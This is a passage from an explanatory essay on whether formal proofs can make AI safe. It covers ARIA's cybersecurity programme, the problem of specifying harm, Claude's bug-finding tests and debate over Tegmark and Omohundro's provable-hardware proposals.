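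In May 2026 ARIA published a new plan that focuses first on cybersecurity. It is funding eight projects with £22 million to see whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android phones. The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the aim now is to make society more resilient. This goal is worthwhile but much more modest than controlling what powerful AI may do.

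### Why nobody can write "harm no one"

A proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved. When the Lean community checked the Riemann proof, they also had to certify that the file stated the right theorem. This was manageable because mathematicians agree on what the hypothesis says. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that software is harder to specify. Someone has to define how an application should behave before an AI can verify it, and designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

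Anthropic's tests show that Claude finds more bugs when it is given a clear rule to check. The researchers gave Claude older versions of programs that contained 21 known bugs. When Claude had to infer from the code what the program was meant to do, it found eight of the bugs using informal correctness proofs. When the researchers stated the rule that each bug broke, it found all 21 with the same method. Help Net Security reports a similar improvement for ordinary code review, from 11 bugs to 20.

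"Harm no one" is far harder to specify than the behaviour of an image decoder. Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the harms people worry about happen in the physical world. Engineers verified parts of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

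Safety is harder still to prove in biology. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating several years of its effects on the human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such a proof would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

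Speech raises a different problem because a chatbot's answer can do harm through the people who read it. An accurate answer, like a genuine photograph, can mislead when someone presents it out of context, and the chatbot cannot determine where its answer will end up. Better science would not solve this problem, because people also disagree about what counts as misleading.

A proof also gives the device no new information about a job, so even a perfectly verified device would treat the same job the same way whether a doctor or a poisoner submitted it.

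### The case for narrower rules

Supporters reply that a rule can be useful without covering every harm. According to a critical response published with Dickson's essay, Dickson attacks a bigger claim than the essay's targets make. Building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. The machine would only have to compare each order with a list, and the proof would establish that it never skips the comparison. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise say that work on provable safety can begin before anyone knows how to formalise "Don't harm humans", because rules about cybersecurity are much easier to write.

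This reply is a convincing reason to do the research. A synthesiser that reliably refused to make smallpox would prevent a terrible harm, even if it could not judge a new virus. Biologists would still have to compile the list and decide how close a match must be. A customer might also order harmless-looking fragments from several machines and join them later, much as someone can get a dangerous answer from a chatbot by asking a series of innocent-looking questions.

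A login rule has a similar limit. Even a computer proved to admit only people with valid credentials will admit a thief who has stolen a password. The proof still rules out every attack that bypasses the login, which would be a large improvement on most current systems.

But the reply does not support Tegmark and Omohundro's broader hope that provable hardware could eliminate misuse, because narrow rules eliminate only the misuse that somebody has described. They also suggest AI programs that expire on a set date, chips that work only in certain places, and chips that need a steady supply of digital tokens. Proofs could make these limits more reliable, but the limits would still restrict only when, where and how much AI is used.

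As AI takes over writing proofs, more of the human work is choosing the rules. Ammann writes that trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and their assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. ARIA's programme therefore also includes research on how groups with different interests can agree on acceptable risks. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a top-level rule that would encode basic human values and that all other rules would have to follow. They do not try to write it, and they leave open which ethical principles anyone could make precise enough for a machine to check.
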